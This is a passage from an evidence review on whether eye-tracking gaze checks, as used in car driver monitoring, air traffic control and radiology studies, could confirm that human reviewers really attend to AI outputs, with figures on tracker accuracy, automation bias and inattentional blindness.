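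The fall in escalated warnings may still be a benefit, since long lapses are more dangerous than short ones. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the trend may mostly reflect that person's behaviour. Every car in the study gave reminders, so the study can't show how the same people would have driven without them.

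Mueller and colleagues coded behaviour only around the reminders. For about a third of the first reminders, human coders could not tell from the video where the driver was looking, sometimes because of darkness or dark sunglasses, which also hinder automatic gaze estimation.

A gaze check might produce better compliance, because drivers would at least have to look up. But they could learn the timing of its reset rule, just as these drivers learned Autopilot's. IIHS president David Harkey blamed what the reminders teach drivers. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), he says that drivers taught to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that.

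### Stronger reminders in the Volvo study

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a second study by IIHS and MIT, followed 29 drivers who each used a Volvo S90 for four weeks. This car also relied on a steering-force sensor. The researchers compared how often drivers ate, groomed themselves, used a phone or did something similar with and without partial automation. They divided the drivers into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the study.

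All three groups were more distracted when they used partial automation. The first two groups became more distracted while using it in the second half of the month. The third group drove after an update had added more urgent colours and sounds to the hands-off warnings, but throughout the month it was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used partial automation, according to IIHS.

This does not show that the stronger warnings failed. The researchers recruited people for the third group based on how much they drove on motorways, and its training emphasised the benefits of the automation, whereas the other groups heard more about its limits. Drivers in all three groups also chose when to turn the automation on. Some may have turned it on because they already wanted to eat or use a phone, in which case the automation was not the only cause of the extra distraction.

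The evidence on drivers' habits in cars with cameras comes mostly from what owners say. IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise is hands-free and monitors the driver with a camera. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) found that Super Cruise users were the most likely to think that other activities were safer with the system on. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, reports that 53% of Super Cruise users felt comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users.

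A camera did not stop these owners from overestimating the automation. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* also reports that about 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said the system had at some point switched off while they were driving and would not restart. But the survey can't isolate the camera's effect, because the systems differ in other ways. For instance, Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may suggest that the car needs less supervision.

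How a system responds to steering may also affect how engaged drivers stay. Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centring the car in its lane when the driver steers, while BlueCruise and ProPILOT Assist keep centring it. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, the lead researcher suggests that drivers may be less willing to intervene if they have to reactivate the system each time they steer.

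### Do these cars crash less?

Crash records measure safety more directly than drivers' habits do, but so far they provide little evidence about gaze checks. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, examined police reports from 17 US states on motorway crashes of the kinds that partial automation might prevent. The study compared Nissan Rogues (model years 2017–2019) and BMWs (2013–2017) that had partial automation with similar cars that had only automatic emergency braking or lane departure prevention.

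The BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly fewer crashes. The Nissans did, but they also crashed less on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would seldom use the system. This suggests that something else about the cars or their owners explained the difference. Cicchino concluded that there was "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes. The data show which cars had the system, but not whether it was on when they crashed.

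These systems required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so the results don't test gaze checks. The closest evidence Cicchino cites is on Super Cruise. Leslie and others found no meaningful difference in crash risk between General Motors vehicles with and without it. LeBlanc and others found that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than without it in similar conditions. But neither comparison separates the camera's effect from the automation's. If the automation made drivers less attentive and the camera made them more attentive, the two effects could cancel out.

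To isolate the effect of the gaze check, researchers would need to compare cars with the same automation but different monitoring. A carmaker could do this by sending a monitoring update to randomly chosen cars first and recording how many crashed in each group. It would need a very large fleet because crashes are rare. If cars using partial automation crash once per million miles and a better gaze check prevents 10% of those crashes, the study would need about 1.5 billion miles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so BlueCruise's first billion hands-free miles would not have been enough for one group.

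### False alarms

The British car magazine What Car? tested distraction warnings in six new cars on a ten-mile loop of rural roads. On the first drive around the loop, the driver watched the road as much as possible. On the second, they looked at the touchscreen, out of the side window or into their lap for up to five seconds at a time.

Four of the cars gave no false distraction warnings on the first lap, according to What Car?'s *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025). The MG HS gave two and the Leapmotor C10 three, including one while the driver was looking straight ahead. Both cars also gave a distraction warning when the driver read a different warning on the instrument panel. The route was short, so a second test could easily have produced different counts.

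Besides giving false alarms, the Leapmotor missed real distraction. It gave no warning when the driver looked at the touchscreen or down into their lap for three seconds. In the Lexus LBX, the test driver got repeated warnings until they raised the seat enough for the camera to see their eyes. The Kia and Volvo systems handled a blocked view better, alerting the driver that the camera was covered instead of reporting distraction.

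Drivers and engineers may disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 US owners whose cars have a camera that can monitor the driver even when partial automation is off. Among those who had received a distraction warning, 43% said that most or every time it sounded, they had not been distracted. Of those who had ever felt wrongly warned, 52% mentioned changing lanes at such moments, and 37% mentioned the navigation, radio or climate controls.

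Many of these warnings were probably correct under the system's rules. Adjusting the radio takes the driver's eyes off the road, even if the driver considers it harmless. The system also gives no warnings while a turn signal is on, so a warning during a lane change may mean the driver had not signalled. Other warnings look more like camera errors. Of the owners who said they were rarely or never looking away when warned, 31% had been shifting in their seat and 13% had been touching their face or head.

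### Who turns the warnings off?

Cox and colleagues found that 87% of the Subaru owners used the system on most or all drives, and 70% wanted it in their next car, although 44% found the warnings annoying. Among owners with a driver profile, which can store the setting, 4% had switched monitoring off, mainly because of too many warnings and annoyance. People who receive many warnings may also be those who look away most, so the drivers who switch monitoring off could be the ones it would help most.

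The consumer group Which? surveyed 1,561 UK car owners in January 2025 and reported that 32% had turned off attention or drowsiness monitoring. This is much higher than the 4% above, but the two results are compatible because Which? counted people who had ever turned the feature off, while the 4% had saved that choice in their profile. The Which? survey also covered many makes and counted distraction and drowsiness monitoring together.

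Both figures may not be representative of drivers in general. Only 1.7% of the Subaru owners invited completed the survey, and most respondents were over 60, an age group that tends to drive distracted less often. They may therefore have received fewer warnings and liked the system more than other drivers would. Even an accurate figure for ordinary driving might not apply to partial automation, where a carmaker can make monitoring a condition of use.

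Neither survey measured whether drivers who kept the warnings on became more attentive. In the Subaru survey, 43% of users agreed that they looked away from the road less with the system on, and 19% believed that a warning had helped them avoid a crash. Drivers can't judge these effects reliably, because someone who looks up at a warning and brakes can't know whether they would have looked up in time anyway.

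### The research NHTSA has planned

NHTSA's *Driver Monitoring System (DMS) in SAE L2 Driver Support Systems* (2025) proposes focus groups with 144 people and a road study with 120 drivers around Phoenix, Arizona. Each driver would use an eye tracker on one 55-minute drive with partial automation. The agency wants to know how well existing systems detect distraction and misuse. A single drive could show where people look when a warning comes, but not how they adapt over several weeks.

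The second proposal, NHTSA's *Assessment of Contextual Driver Monitoring Systems (DMS)* (2026), would put 48 people in a driving simulator. Some would use conventional monitoring based on measures such as gaze and head position. The others would use a prototype that also considers their heart rate, how they handle the car and whether they have looked at a hazard. Participants would read numbers aloud from a tablet while driving, and on the last of four drives they would have to act to avoid a collision. With about 24 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large difference in crashes.

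NHTSA used both notices to invite public comments, which it had to do before seeking the government approval it needs to collect the data. The first comment period ran until October 2025 and the second until August 2026.

In *An Update on NHTSA's Ongoing Human Factors Research Activities*, Lucaites describes a longer agency project, now under way, that records 144 people at three sites for up to 18 months as they use partial automation in everyday driving. The study is long enough to show whether their habits change after the first month, but it covers too little driving to measure an effect on crashes. If each person drove 12,000 miles a year for the full 18 months, the group would cover 2.6 million miles, and at one crash per million miles the study would record two or three crashes.

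## Does looking at something mean noticing what is wrong with it?

People often look at something without noticing what is wrong with it. On a Swedish test track, 21 of 76 drivers supervising an automated car hit an object in their lane, and nearly all of those 21 were looking at the road when it happened. Radiologists have looked straight at an anomaly in a scan without reporting it. People who check AI outputs can also look at an error and miss it, although some ways of looking are associated with better judgments.

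### Eyes on the road, and a crash

Victor and colleagues published the test-track experiments in 2018. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) re-examines the videos of 76 drivers to work out what each one did in the final seconds.

Each driver supervised a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes on a rural test road near Gothenburg. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, which was highly reliable. The Volvo followed another car at up to 70 km/h. Then the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed a stationary object about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The object was an inflatable car for some drivers and a rubbish bag for others. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, so the driver had to act.

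The drivers were better prepared than most car owners. The experimenters had told them that the automation had limits, giving objects in the lane as an example. The drivers could also see the object from a crest 206 metres away, 11 seconds before they reached it, until the car in front hid it again. An experimenter was already checking their gaze, watching each driver's eyes on a video screen and triggering a reminder after long or repeated glances away from the road. This check covered the repeated glances that Ford's system ignored.

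All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. A gaze check would therefore have passed at least 20 of the 21 who crashed. About a third of those 21 never put a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

Holding the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on it crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to (26%). The crash rate was also similar for drivers who met the car (27%) and those who met the bag (28%), so drivers weren't simply choosing to run over something soft.

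### Waiting for the car to act

Many of the drivers had clearly noticed something. Pipkorn and colleagues recorded the first visible sign of surprise, such as a change of expression or a stretch of the neck to see further ahead. Afterwards, they asked drivers how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, typically seven to eight seconds before reaching the object. But those with high trust began steering a median of only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust.

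All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, not the 26 with low trust. Of those who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act, although they had been told it might not.

The researchers explain the delay by expectation. An obstacle appears to grow as a car approaches it. A driver who expects to do the braking reacts to this growth early, while one who expects the car to brake waits longer before concluding that something is wrong. At 70 km/h, the car travels 19 metres for each second of waiting. On this account, many of the drivers saw the object well enough but misjudged what the car would do about it.

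The evidence that trust was the cause is weaker than the evidence about gaze. Drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may naturally say they were relying on the car. The gaze result doesn't depend on what drivers said, but the measure was coarse. The researchers counted any look through the windscreen in the direction of travel as a look at the road, so some drivers may never have looked directly at the object. Ford's system has the same limitation, since it treats the whole windscreen as one zone.

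A simulator study supports the same conclusion. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers took their first evasive action significantly later under partial automation than when they drove themselves, but there was no convincing difference in how soon they first looked at the hazard. Only one result on first looks was significant, and the researchers thought it could be due to chance.

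### Looking without noticing

People can also fail one step earlier, by not noticing what is in front of them at all. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when someone misses a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else.

The best-known medical example is a 2013 experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe. They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of 14 papers, reports that eye tracking showed more than half of those 20 had looked directly at the gorilla.

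A radiologist who misses a gorilla in a lung scan has not necessarily done a bad job, because real scans don't contain gorillas. But more realistic tests also produce many misses. In a study by Williams and others, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also contained a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues point out that radiologists may half expect findings like these, so the misses may not be pure inattentional blindness, though a missed finding affects the patient the same way in either case.

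An experiment by Al-Moteri and others comes closest to testing a gaze check. Forty nursing students monitored a simulated patient whose vital signs showed shock developing from loss of blood and fluids. The researchers treated a look at the relevant signs as evidence of noticing, much as a gaze check would. Hults and colleagues reject that measure and instead count what the students did. By their count, 26 of the 40 looked at the relevant part of the simulation for at least 200 milliseconds but did not respond to the problem. Ford's distraction timer accepted a look of 200 milliseconds as a return of attention to the road.

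Experience doesn't reliably stop people from missing things in plain view. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in one of the prints in a fingerprint-matching task. When the gorilla was large, professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it. The researchers see this as a by-product of skill, because experts learn to filter out whatever doesn't help with the match. Other results are mixed. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. The results may differ because a gun is relevant to police work, while a gorilla is irrelevant to matching fingerprints.

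An expert reviewer may therefore be good at catching errors they have learned to look for but poor at catching new ones. Someone who checks AI-written discharge letters for wrong drug doses could read every line and still approve a letter that names the wrong patient.

### Wrong advice with the evidence in view

AI advice adds another difficulty, because it gives the reviewer an answer before they have formed their own. In a study by Dratsch and others, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer while seeing a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least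 experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them every time, so the evidence against the AI's wrong advice was available. But the reported results don't include eye movements, so they can't show whether the radiologists didn't look at the evidence or looked at it and still deferred to the AI.

Two smaller studies did record gaze. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, 19 intensive-care doctors made prescribing decisions before and after seeing an AI recommendation, which was sometimes deliberately unsafe. They looked at unsafe recommendations significantly more than at safe ones, which suggests they sensed something odd. But they did not look noticeably more at the accompanying explanations, which were meant to help them judge the advice.

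Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays (*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*). In one session, boxes marked suspected growths. The radiologists believed an AI system had drawn the boxes, but the researchers had placed them and had deliberately made some incorrect. At least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same X-rays without boxes. The first two rows of the table come from X-rays with a correct box.

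| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per X-ray, with boxes | 14.6 s | 5.2 s | 13.2 s |
| Median share of lung area searched, with boxes | 86% | 53% | 74% |
| Correct when the box marked a real growth | 83% | 99% | 85% |
| Correct when a box marked a healthy lung | 11 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| The same X-rays without boxes | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct when a growth had no box | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
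| The same X-rays without boxes | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Reader 2 searched the least and was misled the most, but had by far the best score on the X-rays where the boxes were right. A manager who saw only those results would have judged the least careful reader to be the best.

But the way reader 2 looked can't fully explain the errors. Without boxes, this reader was just as quick (4.4 seconds) and searched slightly less of the lungs (47%), yet found eight of the 12 growths that they mostly missed when the AI appeared to have found nothing. Reader 2 may even have looked at those 12 X-rays for longer in the session where they missed more growths. An appendix gives median times of 5.0 and 11.7 seconds for the two sessions, and the longer time belongs to the worse session if the column headings are swapped, as they appear to be from the main results. With three readers and 12 X-rays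 in each group, the study illustrates that this can happen but is too small to estimate how often.

### Why not looking is stronger evidence than looking

A reviewer can look at an output without checking it, although checking it nearly always requires looking at it.

Suppose a reviewer properly checks 50 of 100 outputs. They look at the evidence behind 49 of those and remember the evidence for the other one from earlier. They don't properly check the remaining 50, but their eyes still pass over the evidence for 30 of them.

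| | Looked at the evidence | Did not look |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 49 | 1 |
| Not checked | 30 | 20 |

In an invented example, a manager with no gaze data thinks there is a 50% chance that a reviewer checked a given output. If the gaze data show that the reviewer didn't look at it, the chance drops to 5% (1 in 21). If they did look, it rises only to 62% (49 in 79). The same imbalance will appear whenever people who check almost always look and people who don't check often look as well.

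The size of the imbalance depends on the eye tracker. If it misses one look in ten and records it as "did not look", the reviewer will have checked about six of the 29 outputs in that category. The chance that they checked is then 20%, four times as high, so a supervisor who acted on every missing look would wrongly accuse them one time in five. Trackers can lose far more than that, even in a laboratory. Matsumoto and colleagues required only that the tracker capture more than half of the gaze samples for an X-ray, and they still discarded about 14% of the cases in their main analysis. Lost data must therefore count as "cannot tell", not as a failure to look.

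A driver may also notice brake lights without looking directly at them, because movement and brightness stand out in peripheral vision. Small print doesn't, so the lack of a direct look is stronger evidence that a reviewer missed a dosage than that a driver missed brake lights.

Knowing that a reviewer didn't look somewhere also helps only if the software has a record of where they should have looked. In the X-ray study, the researchers knew the position of every growth. When an AI system summarises a 50-page contract and leaves out a clause, nobody knows which page the missing clause is on until someone finds it.

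### Do richer measures of gaze do better?

Eye-tracking researchers could fairly object that all this concerns a crude measure, since a gaze check in a car detects only which zone the driver is looking at. An eye tracker can also record how long reviewers look at each thing, how much of the material they cover, and whether they go back and forth between an AI's answer and the evidence for it. These patterns might distinguish checking from just looking.

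The clearest support comes from *RelEYEance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tracked people's eyes during a monitoring task like those drone operators do. An AI system suggested alarms, and people could verify each one or save time by trusting it. Gaze patterns linked to verification distinguished people who relied on the AI too much, too little or about right, and these differences affected how well they did the task. In a second study, a model built from these patterns reliably detected over-reliance and under-reliance while people were still working.

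That goes well beyond eye position. But the model classifies how someone is relying on the AI; it doesn't predict whether they will catch a particular false alarm. Alarms are also a favourable case, because designers can often specify in advance what a person must look at to verify one.

**Time spent looking.** In *Misjudging the Machine*, Cho, Taylor and Unberath tested whether gaze predicts how accurately people judge. During some operations, software aligns a three-dimensional scan made before surgery with X-rays taken during it, and a person has to judge whether the alignment is good enough. Participants assessed the alignment by looking at X-rays with the scan's outline drawn on top. The researchers divided each image into patches and gave more weight to looks at patches where the scan and X-ray did not match.

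People who looked at the mismatches more often or for longer made smaller errors. On a scale from zero to one, the error was about 0.22 lower with the most looking than with the least. This is the most direct evidence here that gaze can predict a correct judgment, but it comes from only ten people. The researchers recruited 22 and excluded 12 because eye tracking failed, often because they moved or wore glasses. The study tested four measures of gaze, and a strict correction for four tests would require p below 0.0125. Neither of the two positive results (p = 0.016 and p = 0.022) meets that threshold.

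The weight given to each place a reviewer looks matters as much as the time spent looking. Software can map where two images differ and use that map to distinguish useful looks from idle ones, but no comparable map exists for most written outputs.

Without such a map, a long look is ambiguous. Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, found that in a spatial reasoning task, people who spent a larger share of their time looking at the AI's suggestion agreed with it more. But *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust research, describes frequent looks at an automated system as a standard sign of distrust. Both can be right, because someone who studies how a machine is working is probably monitoring it, while someone who keeps looking at its answer may be about to copy it. A check that counts all time on the page as attention would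 not distinguish monitoring from copying.

In the X-ray study, the reader who searched the least of the lungs was also the most easily misled, which suggests that low coverage might be a useful warning sign. The average effect of AI on coverage differs between studies. The three radiologists searched about ten percentage points more of the lungs with boxes than without, but they always read the X-rays with boxes first, so they may have searched more because the images and equipment were new to them. In a larger mammography study by Gommers and others, which Matsumoto and colleagues summarise, radiologists with AI support covered less of the breast, looked longer at the lesions and were more accurate. A rule requiring wide coverage would have rated these more accurate readings as worse.

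General measures of how widely or unpredictably the eyes move did worse. Cho and colleagues tested two of these and found no significant link with accuracy. The trust review also describes results based on eye-movement patterns as inconsistent.

For a reviewer, the most relevant gaze pattern is probably movement between the AI's answer and the source material. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of AI-assisted chest X-ray reading, argues that a person's final decision can't show whether they returned to the original image, which eye tracking can detect. The study concludes that explanations people can verify against the image support this kind of checking. But returning to the image only gives a reviewer the chance to catch an error, and the doctors who looked longer at unsafe advice show that extra attention can go to the advice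 itself.

**Habits over time.** The Swedish drivers provide a different kind of evidence for richer measures. Their gaze in the last two seconds did not separate those who crashed from those who didn't, but Tivesten and others found three patterns of behaviour in the previous half hour that went with a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road ahead relatively little, keeping the eyes fixed on the centre of the road, and responding slowly to attention reminders. Of the drivers who crashed, 70% had shown the first pattern.

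How useful that would be as a warning depends on how many of the other 55 drivers had the same habit. If half of them did, about 28 safe drivers would be flagged along with the 15 who went on to crash. The patterns also include opposite problems, since a driver can look at the road too little or stare at it too fixedly. A simple target for time spent looking ahead would catch drivers who look too little, but it would reward those who stare.

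Judging one person from patterns found in a group would also require thresholds, and these may not transfer between tasks or even between screen layouts. When Cho and colleagues added circles or arrows to point out possible mismatches, people's fixation counts and durations changed significantly. A threshold set for one layout could therefore give the wrong result for the same reviewer after a software update changes the layout.

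A convincing study would give people realistic AI outputs, some with known errors, and test whether gaze predicts which errors new participants catch. It would also have to show that gaze predicts this better than the time spent on each item, which a computer can record without a camera. George Mason University's *CXC* project uses eye tracking to study how perceived risk affects people's cross-checking of AI outputs, and planned to begin collecting data for its first main study in autumn 2026.

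## Could the same gaze check be used on people who review AI outputs?

The same gaze check could partly work for people who review AI outputs. A camera at a desk could show that a reviewer was present, faced the screen and looked at a large area of it, such as the window containing the source document. An ordinary webcam could not show which paragraph they were reading, and no camera could show that they understood it. Researchers have tested a gaze check for air traffic controllers in simulation and have proposed one for people who review code. There seems to be no public example of a gaze check that verifies whether reviewers attend to AI outputs.

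### How a desk differs from a car

| | Supervising driver | Reviewer at a desk |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the target | A windscreen more than a metre wide | A line of text, or one number in a table |
| Pace | The road keeps coming | The item usually waits |
| Light | Darkness to direct sun | Fairly steady |
| Head movement | Large turns to mirrors and blind spots | Smaller turns, but the person can lean, slouch or move the chair |
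| Screens | One windscreen in a fixed place | One or more monitors, plus paper and a phone |
| Right place to look | Mostly the road ahead | Depends on the item and moves when the reviewer scrolls |
| Calibration | Few drivers would stare at dots before a trip | About a minute at the start of a shift |

Another advantage of the desk is that the software has an exact record of what is on the screen and where, whereas a car has to infer what lies beyond the windscreen. *EyeLiveMetrics* (2026) describes a browser plugin that matches gaze to individual words on a web page while someone reads. Its developers replayed one participant's eye-tracking data through the plugin, and its reading measures correlated at 0.979 or higher with those of commercial software. The test shows that the plugin processes the data correctly, but not that the gaze data were accurate. If a tracker places someone's gaze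 two lines too low, both programs will record the wrong words as read.

Because of this difference in pace, a driver who looks away for five seconds may miss a hazard, while a reviewer who does so loses nothing and may be thinking hard about the item. Some reviewers do work under time pressure, such as a person who watches an AI agent carry out a task and can stop it before it does harm. Their job is more like driving, so a distraction timer suits it better.

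The right place to look is also harder to define. Someone checking an AI summary of a contract might need to look at page 31 of the contract, which could be open in a program the gaze check doesn't cover or printed out on the desk. If only looking at the summary counts as attention, the check will pass a reviewer who reads nothing else and flag one who turns to the contract to verify the summary. The areas that count as attentive therefore have to include the evidence as well as the output.

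### How accurately can a camera at a desk locate gaze?

The Ford camera that the NTSB examined had a maximum error of 4.1°. For a screen 60 cm away, the formula used earlier for the windscreen gives an error of 4.3 cm. If lines of text are 5 mm apart, the estimated gaze point could be more than eight lines too high or too low. To tell one line from the next, the error must stay below half the line spacing, or 2.5 mm, which is about a quarter of a degree.

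Webcams fall far short of that, partly because they lack infrared lamps. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026) reports a typical error of about 3° to 4.5° and concludes that webcams are suited to larger areas of the screen or sustained looks.

Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested Chiasm, a newer webcam tracker, on 505 people using their own computers. Participants calibrated it by looking at nine pulsating dots, then looked at the dots again so the researchers could measure the error. After a further test with static dots, they played a three-minute shooting game that encouraged them to move their heads, then looked at static dots once more. A separate group of 101 people did the same with WebGazer, a widely used open-source tracker.

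The table shows the mean errors in lines of text, assuming a viewing distance of 60 cm, lines half a centimetre apart and entirely vertical error.

| Tracker and condition | Error on screen | Angle | Lines of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiasm, just after calibration | 2.4 cm | 2.3° | 5 |
| Chiasm, after the game | 3.8 cm | 3.6° | 8 |
| Chiasm, after the game, with glasses | 5.0 cm | 4.7° | 10 |
| WebGazer, just after calibration | 4.5 cm | 4.3° | 9 |
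| WebGazer, after the game | 6.2 cm | 5.9° | 12 |
| Dedicated desktop tracker, ideal conditions | 0.5 cm | 0.5° | 1 |

Belopolsky and Perdreau co-founded the company that makes Chiasm and own shares in it, and the company paid for the study. But they published unfavorable results, including the effects of glasses and head movement. They also kept people whose calibration failed. About 9% of participants never got the error below 3 cm in up to three attempts.

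Head movement explains at most part of the increase from 2.4 to 3.8 cm, because the error had already reached 3.2 cm before the game, when participants first looked at static dots. The researchers suspect that static dots hold people's attention less well, in which case part of the measured error comes from people's eyes drifting off the target. The brightness and contrast of the face made no reliable difference, so ordinary variations in room lighting may matter little. Errors were larger on external monitors than on laptop screens (2.9 cm against 2.3 cm) and for people whose eyes were less open.

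Every dot in the test was on the screen, so the test didn't measure whether Chiasm can tell when someone looks off the screen, which is what a gaze check most needs to detect. An inattentive reviewer may be looking at a phone beside the keyboard. When people looked at dots near the edge of the screen, Chiasm tended to place their gaze too close to the middle. If it does the same when someone looks just past the edge, it could record a look at the phone as a look at the document.

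Dedicated desktop trackers use infrared light and are much more accurate. Belopolsky and Perdreau put the error at about 0.5° under optimal conditions, and *Using Eye Movement Data Visualization to Enhance Training of Air Traffic Controllers* used a tracker rated at 0.5° to 1°. An error of that size spans one or two lines of text, which is accurate enough to identify a paragraph. But reviewers don't work in optimal conditions, and in the study of surgical image alignment described earlier, eye tracking failed for more than half of the participants.

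### What could the estimates prove?

These error figures suggest how far a check could go with each kind of equipment.

| Claim about the reviewer | Webcam | Dedicated tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Someone was at the screen | Yes | Yes |
| They were facing it | Yes | Yes |
| They looked at one large window and not the one beside it | Usually | Yes |
| They looked at a particular paragraph | No | Usually |
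| They looked at a particular line | No | Not reliably |
| They understood it or judged it correctly | No | No |

"Someone" is the right word in the first row, because finding a face doesn't establish whose face it is.

How reliably a webcam tracker can tell which window a reviewer is looking at depends on the layout. Suppose a laptop screen 31 cm wide shows an AI output and its source side by side, each in a window 15.5 cm wide. With an error of 3.8 cm, the tracker could confuse the two whenever the reviewer looks at the quarter of either window nearest the border. Stacking three windows is worse, because on a screen about 17 cm high each would be just under 6 cm tall. Even a reviewer looking at the exact centre of the middle window would be less than 3 cm from its edge, which is within the tracker's error.

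Designers could avoid the problem by showing one passage at a time in large type. The software would then only need to check that the reviewer was looking at the screen while each passage was on it. But this would make reviewing harder, because reviewers often find errors by comparing two passages.

### Gaze checks outside cars

The closest working system is for air traffic controllers. *Successful Guidance of Air Traffic Controller's Attention* (Ohneiser, Gürlük and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype with an infrared tracker mounted below a 40-inch radar screen. Software works out which aircraft need attention, such as two on conflicting courses. If the controller doesn't look at them in time, the system puts a frame around their labels, then adds a soft spotlight, and finally a coloured, glowing ring. The cue disappears when the controller looks at the aircraft or moves the mouse over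 them.

The prototype counts a look within a few centimetres of an aircraft as a look at it. This lets controllers move around without the system losing track of their gaze, but one look can count for several aircraft at once. Because a controller can look at an aircraft without noticing the event, the system also tracks whether the event has been dealt with after the look. If that takes too long and the controller hasn't looked again, the cues return.

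Five Hungarian controllers tried the prototype in a simulation lasting about an hour. They rated its acceptability at 7.4 out of 10, compared with 2.8 for the same workstation without it, and reported a lower workload on most measures. Scores rose on one of two situation awareness scales and fell slightly on the other. These are five people's opinions and don't show whether the controllers missed fewer conflicts. In *Attention*, Rataj, Ohneiser and colleagues suggest using a similar approach in other safety-critical industries.

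Air traffic organisations have also considered eye tracking in live operations. In *eyes in the sky enhancing air traffic safety with eye tracking technology* (2024), the British air traffic provider NATS says it hopes to try desk-mounted trackers with volunteer controllers, mainly to learn what puts them under strain. Seeing Machines, a driver-monitoring company, uses *Pioneering eye-tracking technology in Air Traffic Control* to promote its equipment for assessing controllers' alertness and attention while they work.

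Control rooms in process plants, such as chemical works, have not adopted the kind of sensor-based monitoring used on drivers, according to Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025) in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*. In their experiment, the system muted an alarm if the participant had looked at the reading at least twice in the seconds before it set off the alarm, and the reading met a further condition such as being close to its limit. They took this to mean that the participant expected the alarm. The 24 engineering students who took part did not control the simulated process significantly better as a result, although they preferred the gaze-based versions overall. Using gaze this way would be risky with people who review AI outputs, because a system that removes a safeguard when someone looks at a problem will fail whenever they look without noticing it.

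Remote driving, in which a person in a control room steers a vehicle by video, is closer to the original setting. Draft German rules required equipment that checks the remote driver's attention. GDV, the German insurers' association, called this insufficient because remote drivers spend more of their time monitoring than ordinary drivers do, and asked for a newer generation of system. The final rules, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), require whoever operates such a vehicle to have independent researchers study the effects on the remote driver. They took effect on 1 December 2025 and last for five years, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) mentions equipment that monitors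 operators' fatigue as one possible part of a control centre's safety plan.

### Proposals for reviewers

The closest proposal for people who check text on a screen comes from code review. In *Quality Evaluation of Modern Code Reviews Through Intelligent Biometric Program Comprehension*, Hijazi, Durães and colleagues use an inexpensive desktop eye tracker to find regions of code that a programmer has not reviewed well, so the programmer can return to them. Their system also uses pupil measurements, heart rate, the reviewer's expertise, the complexity of the code and the time spent. It predicted review quality with 87.77% accuracy.

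That result is encouraging, but it combines so many measures that we can't tell how much gaze contributed, so an employer who bought only the eye tracker could not expect the same accuracy. The extra sensors also don't measure attention to errors. *Intelligent Biofeedback Augmented Content Comprehension TellBack* describes a related system that used pupil and heart data to classify regions of content as difficult or not difficult, with 83% accuracy. Detecting difficulty isn't enough to check whether a reviewer is attending to errors, because a false statement in an AI output can be very easy to read.

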